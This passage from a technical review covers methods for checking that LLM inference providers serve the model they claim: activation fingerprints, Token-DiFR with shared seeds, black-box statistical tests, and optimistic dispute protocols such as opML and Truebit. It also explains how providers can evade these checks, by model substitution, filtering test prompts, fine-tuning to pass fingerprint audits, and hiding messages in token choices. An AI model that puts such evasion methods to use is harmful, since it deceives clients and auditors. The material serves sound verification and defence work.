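Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five models with 13 to 70 billion weights, substituting models with up to 7 billion. It flagged between 3.0% and 4.4% of honest responses and missed fewer than 3% of the substitutions. If a client combines the results of 30 independent prompts, both error rates fall below 1 in 100,000. The client's part takes less than a hundredth of a second per prompt and uses about 1.4 gigabytes of memory.

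A provider that collects several hundred prompts under one secret can still train an adapter to convert a small model's activations into a passable copy of the genuine large model's. The platform therefore has to replace each secret after 400 to 600 prompts. It also has to retrain the networks after about 200,000 secrets, which takes less than 1.5 hours on one GPU.

SVIP's biggest weakness is that it covers only the prompt. A provider can run the genuine model once over the prompt, return a valid result, and have a small model write the entire answer. The published tests also don't show whether SVIP can detect a quantized copy of the right model, whose activations would be much closer to the genuine ones than a much smaller model's.

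### A matching fingerprint doesn't show who wrote the answer

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR cover the answer as well as the prompt, but as described earlier, they test whether the text and the activations are consistent, which doesn't establish what generated the text.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can exploit this to save money by having a small model write the answer, then running the large model over it in one prefill pass to produce the fingerprints. The provider still has to keep the large model loaded, so it saves no memory, but it does save computing time, because prefill takes it as little time as it takes the verifier. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a cheater gains little because it must run the correct model anyway and so uses the resources it wanted to save, but this is true only for memory.

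For example, suppose decoding a token with the large model takes 1 unit of compute, prefill takes 0.25 and decoding with the small model takes 0.1. The cheater then uses 0.35 units per token, 65% less than decoding with the large model. Tightening the threshold won't help, because every fingerprint is genuine.

The verifier could measure how probable the text is, usually by its cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the genuine model gives each token. A worse model often writes text with a higher cross-entropy. But the provider can lower the temperature until the average matches that of the genuine model's text. When Karvonen and colleagues did this with 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance.

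### Token-DiFR: scoring each word under a shared seed

Cross-entropy is easy to manipulate because a model with random sampling could plausibly write a great many different texts. A shared seed rules out nearly all of them. Token-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, uses this to give every token a score:

```
score = (logit + noise) of the verifier's token
        − (logit + noise) of the provider's token
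```

The noise here already includes the effect of the temperature. In the earlier example, "Paris" had a total of 5.2 and "Lyon" 4.6. The score is 0 if the provider returned "Paris" and 0.6 if it returned "Lyon". A score of 0.6 is more than rounding would normally cause. If the noise for "Lyon" had been 1.69 instead of 1.1, its total would have been 5.19 and its score only 0.01, so the verifier would have had little reason for suspicion.

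Some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. If the provider returns one of these, its score would be infinite, so the verifier caps it. The verifier then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from runs it knows are honest.

The check needs many tokens because most words in a text are easy to predict, so the evidence comes from the few positions where the choice was close. More than 98% of tokens typically matched between honest runs, but a 4-bit copy of the model still matched on 92% to 93%. Even a provider that used the wrong seed picked the same token 76% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

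Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of the three models they tested. It gave these AUC values:

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A detector can have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms. When Karvonen and colleagues considered only false alarm rates below 1%, the AUC for 4-bit weights was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. A network that slashes should therefore plan on checking at least a thousand tokens. The paper puts the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so this is affordable.

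Token-DiFR can also detect faults in the sampling step, which activation fingerprints can't do. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the logits and picked one of the most likely candidates at random. Token-DiFR detected it easily in Llama 3.1 8B. In the Qwen model, it missed the mildest version, which chose between the top two tokens, until they changed how they averaged the scores. When they counted only the rare, very large scores, 10,000 tokens were enough to separate the buggy output from correct output perfectly. A check like this on Anthropic's own traffic might have caught its 2025 sampling bug much sooner.

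### Honest hardware can look like cheating

The averages depend on which deployments the verifier accepts as honest. Mixing GPU types and inference engines hardly affected detection for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but affected it greatly for Qwen3-30B-A3B. An honest run of that model on A100 chips had an average score of 0.02 against an H200 reference, the same as a run with an 8-bit KV cache.

Changing the software had an even larger effect. The unquantized model scored 0.06 on average in HuggingFace's software, and the 4-bit copy scored 0.05 in vLLM, leaving out tokens that the sampling settings would have excluded. A verifier who used this average alone and accepted the HuggingFace deployment would also have to accept the 4-bit copy. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the HuggingFace runs from their main results for this model because they thought such a large deviation shouldn't count as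 harmless noise. They leave it to the user to decide which differences are acceptable.

This also limits what a verifier can learn by collecting more tokens. If the provider uses the 4-bit copy for a tenth of its requests, the average score is about 0.005, which is well inside the range of honest runs. Even a million tokens wouldn't show whether the provider had used the copy. Scoring each answer separately works better if the answers are long enough.

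The simplest remedy is for the provider and verifier to use the same type of GPU, the same number of chips and the same engine. With this setup, Token-DiFR detected every change in the table, including the small shift in temperature, within a few thousand tokens. A verifier without matching hardware can instead set its tolerance on one reference machine. It runs the model there with a change it is willing to accept, such as an 8-bit KV cache, and flags any provider whose scores are higher than the scores from that run. A provider can then make changes up to this limit without being flagged.

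### Five providers of Llama 3.1 8B

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried Token-DiFR on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and scored about 500,000 tokens per company. For comparison, they ran four versions of the model themselves: one with 16-bit weights, one with 8-bit weights, one with an 8-bit KV cache and one with 4-bit weights.

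Groq's score was between those of the 16-bit version and the one with an 8-bit KV cache, which fits its claim to serve the model at close to 16-bit precision. SiliconFlow's score was close to that of the 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The study doesn't explain Hyperbolic's score.

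The check therefore found deviations, but someone had to read the outputs to interpret them. It also tested only how these companies handled requests at temperature zero. A dishonest provider could use the genuine model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else, so a client who wants to check ordinary traffic needs the seed.

### What a shared seed requires

The client should choose the seed. If the provider chose the seed, it could generate a hundred answers with a hundred seeds and return the one it liked best, and that answer would pass the check. The client also has to send a seed with ordinary requests, because otherwise the provider could recognize a test by its seed.

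The provider also has to disclose its sampling procedure, since the same seed gives different tokens under different procedures. vLLM adds noise to the logits, while HuggingFace's software uses one random number to pick from the list of probabilities. The procedure is usually a few dozen lines of code and rarely affects speed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open models agree on a standard one, or at least offer it as an option.

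Speculative decoding complicates the check because the provider would have to record how it arrived at each token, and the verifier would have to run both the small model and the large one. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to do this but haven't tested it.

Even with a shared seed, the provider has some freedom to alter the answer. If honest machines disagree on up to 2% of tokens, a 1,000-token answer has about 20 places where a different choice might look like rounding. A provider could use these to steer the text slightly or hide a short message in it. It couldn't substitute a different answer without raising the score, so the seed provides fairly strong evidence of authorship.

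### Who can rerun an answer

The methods differ in what they demand from each side:

| Method | What the provider sends besides the answer | What the verifier needs | Does it test who wrote the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Weights and full text | No |
| Activation-DiFR | Often less than 1 byte per token | Weights and full text | No |
| VeriLLM | Commitments and activations for every segment | One segment's weights and its recorded inputs | Partly, at temperature zero |
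| SVIP | About 4 kilobytes per prompt | Small networks and a secret | No |
| Token-DiFR | Nothing | Weights, full text, sampling settings and seed | Yes |

The full text includes the provider's hidden prompt. If the verifier doesn't know that prompt, or formats the conversation differently, an honest provider will appear to be cheating. A provider of an open-weight model could prevent this by publishing its template and hidden prompt.

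With closed weights, the developer is the natural verifier. It can rerun samples of its own traffic to find bugs or to check a cloud company that serves its model. An outside auditor could do the same with a copy of the weights, but the developer would have to trust the auditor to keep them secret.

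## Testing a provider from its answers alone

A client can test a provider even if the provider doesn't share its seed or activations. The client sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, called the reference, and compares the two sets of answers. With random sampling, even honest answers differ, so the client uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets could plausibly come from the same distribution, meaning the same probabilities over all possible answers. Each check uses a whole batch of answers, so the power β and the false alarm rate α refer to batches here.

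### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, mostly used prompts that asked the model to continue a paragraph from Wikipedia. They took 25 prompts and collected about ten answers to each from both sides, with up to 50 tokens per answer. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by the share of positions where the tokens match, and then computed:

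```
distance = average similarity within the reference's answers
         + average similarity within the provider's answers
         − 2 × average similarity between the two sets
```

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose the reference's answers match one another at 20% of positions, the provider's at 24%, and the two sets match each other at only 15%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.14. This distance is a form of maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. To see how large the distance can get by chance, the client repeatedly draws two sets from the reference and compares them. For α = 5%, it flags a provider whose distance is larger than 95% of these chance distances.

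The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models when it compared tokens. APIs often return plain text, so the test then has to compare characters, which is harder. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, the character version always detected a 4-bit copy and detected the older Llama 3 8B 76% of the time. It flagged an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an honest provider.

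In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference. Eleven failed, or 35%:

| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale | 13 | 0 |

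Running one set of prompts on an endpoint cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. But its published sample answers also resemble one another more than the reference's do, and a lower temperature could cause that with the right weights in place. Together passed every test even though it disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass is not evidence of full precision. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, as the paper discloses.)

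### Ranking each answer among a hundred others

A provider might notice a client who sends the same odd prompt ten times, so in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt only once and take their prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt, the client generates 100 answers with its own copy of the model and ranks the provider's answer among them.

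The client orders the answers by score. At each position in an answer, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer that always uses the most probable token scores zero, and answers with less probable tokens score higher.

If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is a 101st draw from the same source, so it is equally likely to land in any place from the lowest score to the highest. Over 100 prompts, about ten of the provider's answers should fall in the lowest tenth, ten in the next tenth, and so on. A substitute model tends to use tokens that are less likely under the reference model, which pushes its answers towards the top. The client tests whether the places are spread evenly enough. An even spread does not quite prove that the models match, because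 two models can write different texts with the same scores.

The client needs logits only from its own copy of the model. It has to generate 10,000 short answers locally, but the provider receives only 100 ordinary requests.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends some share of its requests to a quantized copy of the model. They averaged the test's power, the rate at which it flags the provider, over all shares from zero to one. A test that flagged 5% of providers at random would score 0.05.

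| Quantized copy | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

So a provider that advertises 16-bit weights could use 8-bit ones instead, halving the memory they take up, with little risk of being caught by either test. Other text-only methods do no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks hardly help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Checking for exact matches at temperature zero would flag every provider, since across 100 prompts, none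 of the commercial APIs' answers matched those from a local copy.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53. He built a fingerprint from ten such questions, on topics such as numbers, colors, animals and cities, each asked in four languages.

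To enrol a model, the verifier asks a deployment it trusts each question many times and records how often each answer comes up. To audit an endpoint, it asks the endpoint some of the same questions and compares the frequencies using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If the trusted deployment always returns 42 and the endpoint returns 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the divergence is 0.31. The verifier averages the divergence over the questions and accepts the endpoint if the average is below a threshold.

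Bruckner tested this on 165 models for $34.44 in total. He reported an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors) of 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight, which take about 120 one-word answers. Even 7.3% is too high to justify a penalty, because if a tenth of endpoints were fake, about four in ten flagged endpoints would be honest.

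These error rates would probably also be higher in practice. The genuine trials compared two halves of the same model's answers, collected from the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The impostors were all the other models in the study, most of them unrelated to the one they replaced, whereas a dishonest provider would probably substitute a closely related model. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before answering, including some flagship models, because their answers don't come directly from a single pass.

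### Mixing in a few bad answers

Partial substitution weakens these tests much more than it weakens a check that can expose a single bad answer. If a provider sends a share s of its requests to a substitute model, its average answer moves only a fraction s of the way from the genuine model's to the substitute's. MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to s² of its full value. At s = 20%, only 4% of the MMD is left, and the client needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

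Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models into genuine ones. When 20% of the answers came from the copies, the MMD test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, show that the number of answers needed can grow in proportion to 1/s instead of 1/s² if the substitute often gives answers that the genuine model almost never gives. The client can then count these answers instead of comparing averages. Their method also uses requests for random numbers and strings. For clearly different commercial models, it typically separated honest endpoints from diluted ones with about 64 queries at s = 5% and 8 queries at s = 40%. If the client already has samples from the substitute, it can also estimate s to within about 0.04. But 54 of the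 272 model pairs they examined were too hard to separate, many because the two models were closely related.

Partial substitution is even harder to detect when a test must allow for honest differences between providers. Providers choose their own temperatures, hidden prompts and penalties for repeated words, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* set the thresholds of the MMD and rank tests high enough to accept a range of such settings. With those thresholds, neither test could detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

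The paper's own method relies on the observation that an honest choice of setting, such as temperature, shifts all of a provider's answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that don't fit. The auditor runs the claimed model over each answer and measures how surprising the text is compared with that model's normal output. The auditor then picks the single temperature at which the batch looks typical and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. In one setup, an endpoint fails if more than seven of 200 answers exceed that limit.

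When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. It performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. On longer answers, it flagged this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of them.

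### Providers who recognize the test

All of these tests fail if the provider recognizes them and answers with the genuine model. Asking the model to identify itself is especially unreliable. Cai and colleagues found that models give at most their family name, not their size or precision, and that a hidden prompt telling a model it was Llama often changed its answer.

Bruckner considers three kinds of adversary. An oblivious provider substitutes a model without looking at the traffic, and the fingerprint should reveal the substitution. A filtering provider recognizes published test questions and routes them to the genuine model. Bruckner proposes rewording or translating the questions for each audit, though he hasn't yet tested whether rewording leaves the fingerprint unchanged. An emulating provider makes the substitute imitate the genuine model's answer frequencies. Bruckner argues that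 doing this for arbitrary everyday questions amounts to running the genuine model.

The last two arguments seem too optimistic. A filter doesn't need the exact wording if it can detect requests for a random one-word answer, and few ordinary customers send dozens of those. The emulator likewise only has to imitate the model on this narrow kind of question. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, an attack that fine-tunes a weaker model to pass fingerprinting audits.

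Natural prompts sent once each are harder for a provider to filter. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method against a provider who knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for prompts that would expose the substitute. A shared seed would give the provider much less opportunity to do this, but the provider has to agree to use one.

### What a difference in the answers means

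A failed test shows that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference's, which could be because of a bug, an update, a changed setting or fraud. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the MMD method flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the method flagged the service only 21% of the time.

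Honest deployments of the same model differ so often that a sensitive test will find differences between nearly all of them. Zhang, Zhang and Qin distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model, and attribute this to quantization and kernels. API-TAIL's method would have flagged one model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time if its calibration had left out repetition penalties. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, warn that hidden prompts can make text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers for substitution, and propose instead comparing which tools a model calls. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) adds undisclosed search and other tools to the possible explanations for a difference.

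Answers that match another specific model are stronger evidence of substitution than answers that only fail to match the claimed one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang et al.) describes a result as consistent with substitution only when there is such a match, and even then treats the match as evidence of which model is running, not proof. One endpoint in that audit was advertised as GPT-5, but its fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

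If an open-weight provider fails a test, a client can sensibly ask about its settings and then rerun some answers with a shared seed. Slashing a provider's stake because of a failed test alone would punish many honest providers.

### When only the developer has the model

A client can't run a closed model itself, so it has to use the developer's official API as the reference. This works well against crude fraud by resellers. *KBF* (2026), which tests models with questions at the edge of their knowledge, detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions among 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. Some fraud is visible without a special test. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers they examined.

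Many people use unofficial resellers because the official API is unavailable in their country or too expensive, so they can't easily collect a reference. Official channels can also differ from each other. Bruckner found a distance of 0.392 between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI, not far below the median of 0.463 for two different models. An auditor would have to decide which one to treat as genuine.

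A client also can't use the official API to test the developer that runs it. If a bug like Anthropic's in 2025 degrades the official service, a reseller that forwards requests to it will still match it. The client can, however, compare an endpoint's current answers with its past ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most probable next token, so a small change in the model noticeably shifts how often each appears. The method needs only the returned tokens and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods. It can detect a change, but it can't show whether the endpoint was serving the right model when the client started watching.

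## Accepting answers unless someone challenges them

A failed statistical test leaves the client and the provider arguing about what went wrong. If honest machines produce identical numbers, a third party can settle the argument by rerunning a tiny part of the computation. Optimistic verification uses this to accept every answer by default, unless someone challenges it within a set time, called the challenge period. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, describe how this works for AI models:

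1. A client posts a request.
2. A provider who has put down a stake runs the model and posts the answer.
3. Anyone else with a stake can rerun the request, and can challenge the answer if theirs is different.
4. In a dispute, the two sides narrow their disagreement down to a single step. A referee reruns that step, and the loser forfeits its stake.
5. If no challenge succeeds before the period ends, the answer becomes final.

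The referee does nothing unless there is a dispute. In opML it is a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain.

### Finding the disputed step

Suppose a computation has 1,024 steps. Both sides start from state 0, which contains the model and the input, but they report different final states. A state may be many gigabytes, so they exchange only hashes. In each round they compare hashes at the midpoint of the range still in dispute. If the hashes match, the disagreement started in the second half, and otherwise there is one in the first half. If the provider's computation goes wrong at step 700, the search runs like this:

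| Round | State compared | Hashes match? | Range still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 696 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 698 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 699 to 700 |

The referee takes state 699, runs step 700 and compares the result with both claims. This method, called bisection, needs only one more round each time the number of steps doubles, so a million steps take 20 rounds.

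A cheater can also lie about the midpoints, but this only changes where the search ends. The remaining range always starts with a state that both sides accept and ends with one they dispute. An honest party accepts only correct states, so the referee runs the last step from a correct state and gets the honest party's result. A party that stops replying loses when its time runs out.

The referee doesn't need the whole state either. In opML, a state is the memory of a simple simulated computer, organised as a Merkle tree. The two sides open only the pieces of memory that the disputed step uses.

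Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this idea, called refereed delegation, for a client who sends the same job to several cloud companies and assumes that at least one is honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, adapted it for Truebit, a system that uses Ethereum as the referee. A blockchain referee must do very little work, because many computers repeat every calculation. According to Conway and colleagues, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices would far exceed Ethereum's limit for one block. In Truebit, the provider can also post several evenly spaced states per round to shorten the search. With 32 states per round, the example takes two rounds instead of ten, but each round puts more data on the blockchain.

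Optimistic rollups, such as Arbitrum and Optimism, use similar disputes to check financial transactions. They process the transactions outside Ethereum and post the results to it.

### How opML divides a neural network

The simplest way to divide a neural network is by layer. *Game of Coding* (2026) gives the example of a function with four layers. If the two sides agree on the output of the second layer and disagree on the third, the referee runs only the third. But a single layer of a large language model is far too much work for a blockchain, so opML continues the search down to a single processor instruction.

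opML searches in two phases because translating the whole model into instructions for the simulated computer would be impractical. That computer can't use a GPU and has at most 4 gigabytes of memory, while the 7-billion-weight Llama model in the paper takes up about 26. In the first phase, the two sides bisect the model's computation graph, whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplications that each side can compute on its own GPU. Once they find the disputed node, they translate only that node into instructions and bisect those. The simulated computer loads data as needed.

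With 1,000 nodes of a million instructions each, a search takes about 30 rounds whether it has one phase or two, but the two-phase version has to track about a million states instead of a billion.

Conway and colleagues report that opML can handle the 7-billion-weight model within 32 gigabytes of memory on an ordinary PC without a GPU. They expect the two-phase design to be tens or even hundreds of times faster than the one-phase design, based on typical hardware speeds rather than timed disputes. opML uses fixed-point numbers and software arithmetic to make honest results identical, and this can slightly reduce the model's accuracy.

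### How Verde finds the disputed operation

In Verde, by Arun and colleagues at Gensyn, the client gives the same job to two or more providers, and a dispute starts if their outputs differ. A referee finds the training or inference step where the providers diverge, then the first operation within that step where they diverge. The search can stop at a whole operation because the referee can be an ordinary computer, such as the client's own.

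For each operation, the providers hash a short record of what the operation is, how it connects to others, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee opens the first record on which they disagree. There are three cases:

- The operation or its connections differ. The referee knows the model's design, so it can see which record is wrong.
- An input differs. The input came from the starting state or from an earlier operation, and the providers have already agreed on both. The referee asks for the Merkle proof or the earlier record that shows the right hash.
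- Only an output differs. The referee gets the inputs from the providers and runs the operation.

Only the last case requires the referee to run part of the model. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model. The largest operation in most language models, part of the attention mechanism, can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes each.

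Most of the overhead falls on the providers. During training, they have to save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes, and a dispute makes each provider repeat up to 6% of the training. Saving 100 checkpoints reduces the repeated training to about 1% but takes up a few terabytes.

In inference, most of the extra computing comes from running the job twice and from using reproducible operators, which give the same results on different chips. On an 80-gigabyte A100, Llama 8B took 1.98 times as long with these operators, so two runs need about four times the computing of one ordinary run. A client who duplicates only a random 1% of requests still needs about twice the computing, because every request uses the slower operators.

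*TAO* (2025) keeps the ordinary fast operators by giving each operation a tolerance. The search looks for an operation where the two sides' results differ by more than rounding should cause. The final check uses a mathematical limit on the rounding error, or a committee vote if that limit is too loose. The vote relies on most of the committee being honest.

### When one honest checker is enough

In opML, a single honest checker can defeat a wrong answer. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers has a 50% chance of being malicious, at least one is honest 99.9% of the time. This assumes that the checkers are independent, but they might all run the same 4-bit copy of the model or, as Arun and colleagues warn, use the same data centre. If all of Verde's providers are dishonest and give different answers, the referee exposes all but one of them and still accepts a wrong answer.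 If they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute starts.

The honest checker also needs the input, the weights and a way to reach the referee in time. Dishonest challengers can delay a correct answer by starting disputes one after another. If ten challengers each start a one-day dispute in turn, the answer might become final ten days late, even though all ten lose their stakes.

*EigenAI* requires more participants to be honest. It settles disputes by committee vote, so it assumes that at least two-thirds of the stake is honest. It also encrypts requests, and the committee can decrypt them only inside enclaves (protected areas of a chip). This keeps requests private, but outside watchers can't read them, so they can't rerun them alone and have to ask the network for an audit.

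### Why checkers stop checking

If nobody cheats, a checker pays for reruns and never earns a reward. A checker who wants to make money therefore stops, and then cheating is safe. Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena described this problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, in 2015. The earlier stake calculations assumed a fixed checking rate q, but in an open challenge system the rate depends on whether checking is profitable.

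Conway and colleagues model this as a game between one provider and one checker. Neither can gain by changing course alone when:

```
chance that the provider cheats  =  C / (R + L)
chance that the checker checks   =  (B + C) / (B + S)
```

Suppose running the model costs 1, the reward for catching a cheater is 50, and the provider's stake is 100. Suppose also that the provider gains nothing from undetected cheating beyond the saved computation, and that the checker loses nothing when a wrong answer goes undetected. The provider then cheats 2% of the time and the checker checks 1% of answers, so almost all the wrong answers become final.

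Doubling the reward would halve the cheating, but no reward eliminates it. In this model, a larger stake leads the checker to check less often, so it doesn't reduce cheating unless the reward grows with it. Clients with a lot to lose have a reason to check without any reward, but many of them can't run the AI model.

Adding checkers doesn't solve the problem, since each may rely on the others to do the work, as *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) notes that rollups typically pay checkers nothing for continuous work when there is no error to challenge. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) finds that the incentives in a formal model of rollups don't lead participants to behave as the designers expect.

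### Forced errors with a jackpot

Truebit makes sure there are always some errors to find. In about one task in a thousand, the provider has to present a wrong answer, and whoever challenges it wins a jackpot. The provider first commits to a correct answer and an incorrect one. A secret the provider fixed earlier and the hash of the next blockchain block then determine which one it must present. Checkers can't tell whether an error is forced until they have decided whether to challenge it. The client gets the correct answer afterwards.

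The jackpot has to be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check to pay for all the checks that find nothing. Truebit funds it by taxing every task, and Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate the tax at 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost. Even at the lower rate, the tax would pay for five more machines to run the task.

If k checkers challenge the same forced error, each receives the jackpot divided by 2^(k−1), so three challengers get a quarter each. This stops anyone from profiting by challenging under several names, but it also allows sabotage, because someone who finds a forced error can challenge it a hundred times and reduce every share to almost nothing. If honest checkers then give up, the saboteur can post a false answer. Teutsch and Reitwießner advise checkers to choose tasks at random and to decide whether to stay by counting the other checkers' deposits rather than looking at recent payouts.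 This protects the network only if enough checkers follow the advice.

Forced errors also don't ensure that checkers run the right model. If the provider and a checker both use the same 4-bit copy of the model, their hashes match on ordinary tasks and differ on forced errors, so the checker can win jackpots without exposing the provider.

### Compulsory tests and proofs of work done

opML instead penalizes checkers who don't do the work. Before revealing the answer, the provider posts a hash of it combined with the provider's own address. Each checker hashes the answer with its own address and has to respond if the result is below a threshold. A checker can't tell whether it has to respond without knowing the answer, and it pays a penalty if it wrongly stays silent. If the chance of having to respond is p and the penalty is G, a lazy checker loses pG per request on average. Running the model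 costs less than that if pG is greater than C.

In the paper's example, C is $0.001, p is 0.1% and G is $1. The blockchain fees and the interest on the locked-up deposit come to $0.002 per request. That is twice the cost of the inference, although Conway and colleagues consider it cheap. The checker also has to rerun every request, so ten checkers would cost about 30 times as much as the original inference. The network would also have to pay them a regular fee, because if nobody cheats, a diligent checker loses C on every request and would do better not to sign up.

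*Looking for Attention* proposes testing rollup checkers at random and penalizing wrong or late responses. Combined with a fixed fee, such tests give checkers a reason to keep working even when there are no real cheaters to catch, but somebody has to pay for the checking whether or not it finds anything.

A network can also reward people for proving that they ran the computation. In a variant of Truebit, participants build a Merkle tree from snapshots of their computation and a personal secret, then reveal a randomly chosen snapshot. Each participant's secret is different, so copying someone else's root doesn't work. But an owner with ten accounts can run the computation once and produce ten proofs. *One Node, Two Roles* therefore counts the operators who run the computation independently rather than the paid accounts.

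### An answer cannot be taken back

The challenge period in rollups is usually a week because checkers need time to notice an answer, rerun the computation and complete a dispute. If both sides have an hour for each move, ten rounds of bisection alone can take 20 hours. Conway and colleagues suggest comparing more states per round and using cryptographic proofs to settle many steps at once. They think this could make confirmation almost instant, but they haven't demonstrated it.

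The client can receive the answer immediately while the network holds the payment and the stake until the challenge period ends. This protects the client's money fairly well but does much less for whoever uses the answer. Before the period ends, a person may have followed bad medical advice, or an agent may have deleted the wrong files. Waiting is impractical for most agents. An agent that waited a week after each of 200 model calls would need almost four years to finish its task.

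*EigenAI* lists trading and treasury-management bots among its main uses. A successful challenge usually can't reverse a trade, so a bot must either wait until the answer can no longer be challenged or rely on the stake to deter cheating. Prediction markets suit this approach better because a market can hold the money until the ruling is final.

### What was running in 2026

The tools that companies documented in 2026 relied more on full reruns than on step-by-step disputes. As of April 2026, EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview* described a service for open-weight models, available on request. EigenCloud said it would publish its inference software so that anyone with an H100 chip could rerun a request. It listed checks by independent operators only as a target for general release, so the service did not yet seem to include the challenge protocol described in the *EigenAI* paper.

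EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* reports that outputs always matched on the same GPU model and never matched across different ones. EigenCloud's matrix multiplications ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of Nvidia's library. But the service doesn't process requests in batches, which probably reduces its capacity by much more than the 2% to 5% slowdown in matrix multiplication. A related product, EigenCompute, used enclaves in its first release, and EigenCloud described security based on stakes as a long-term aim.

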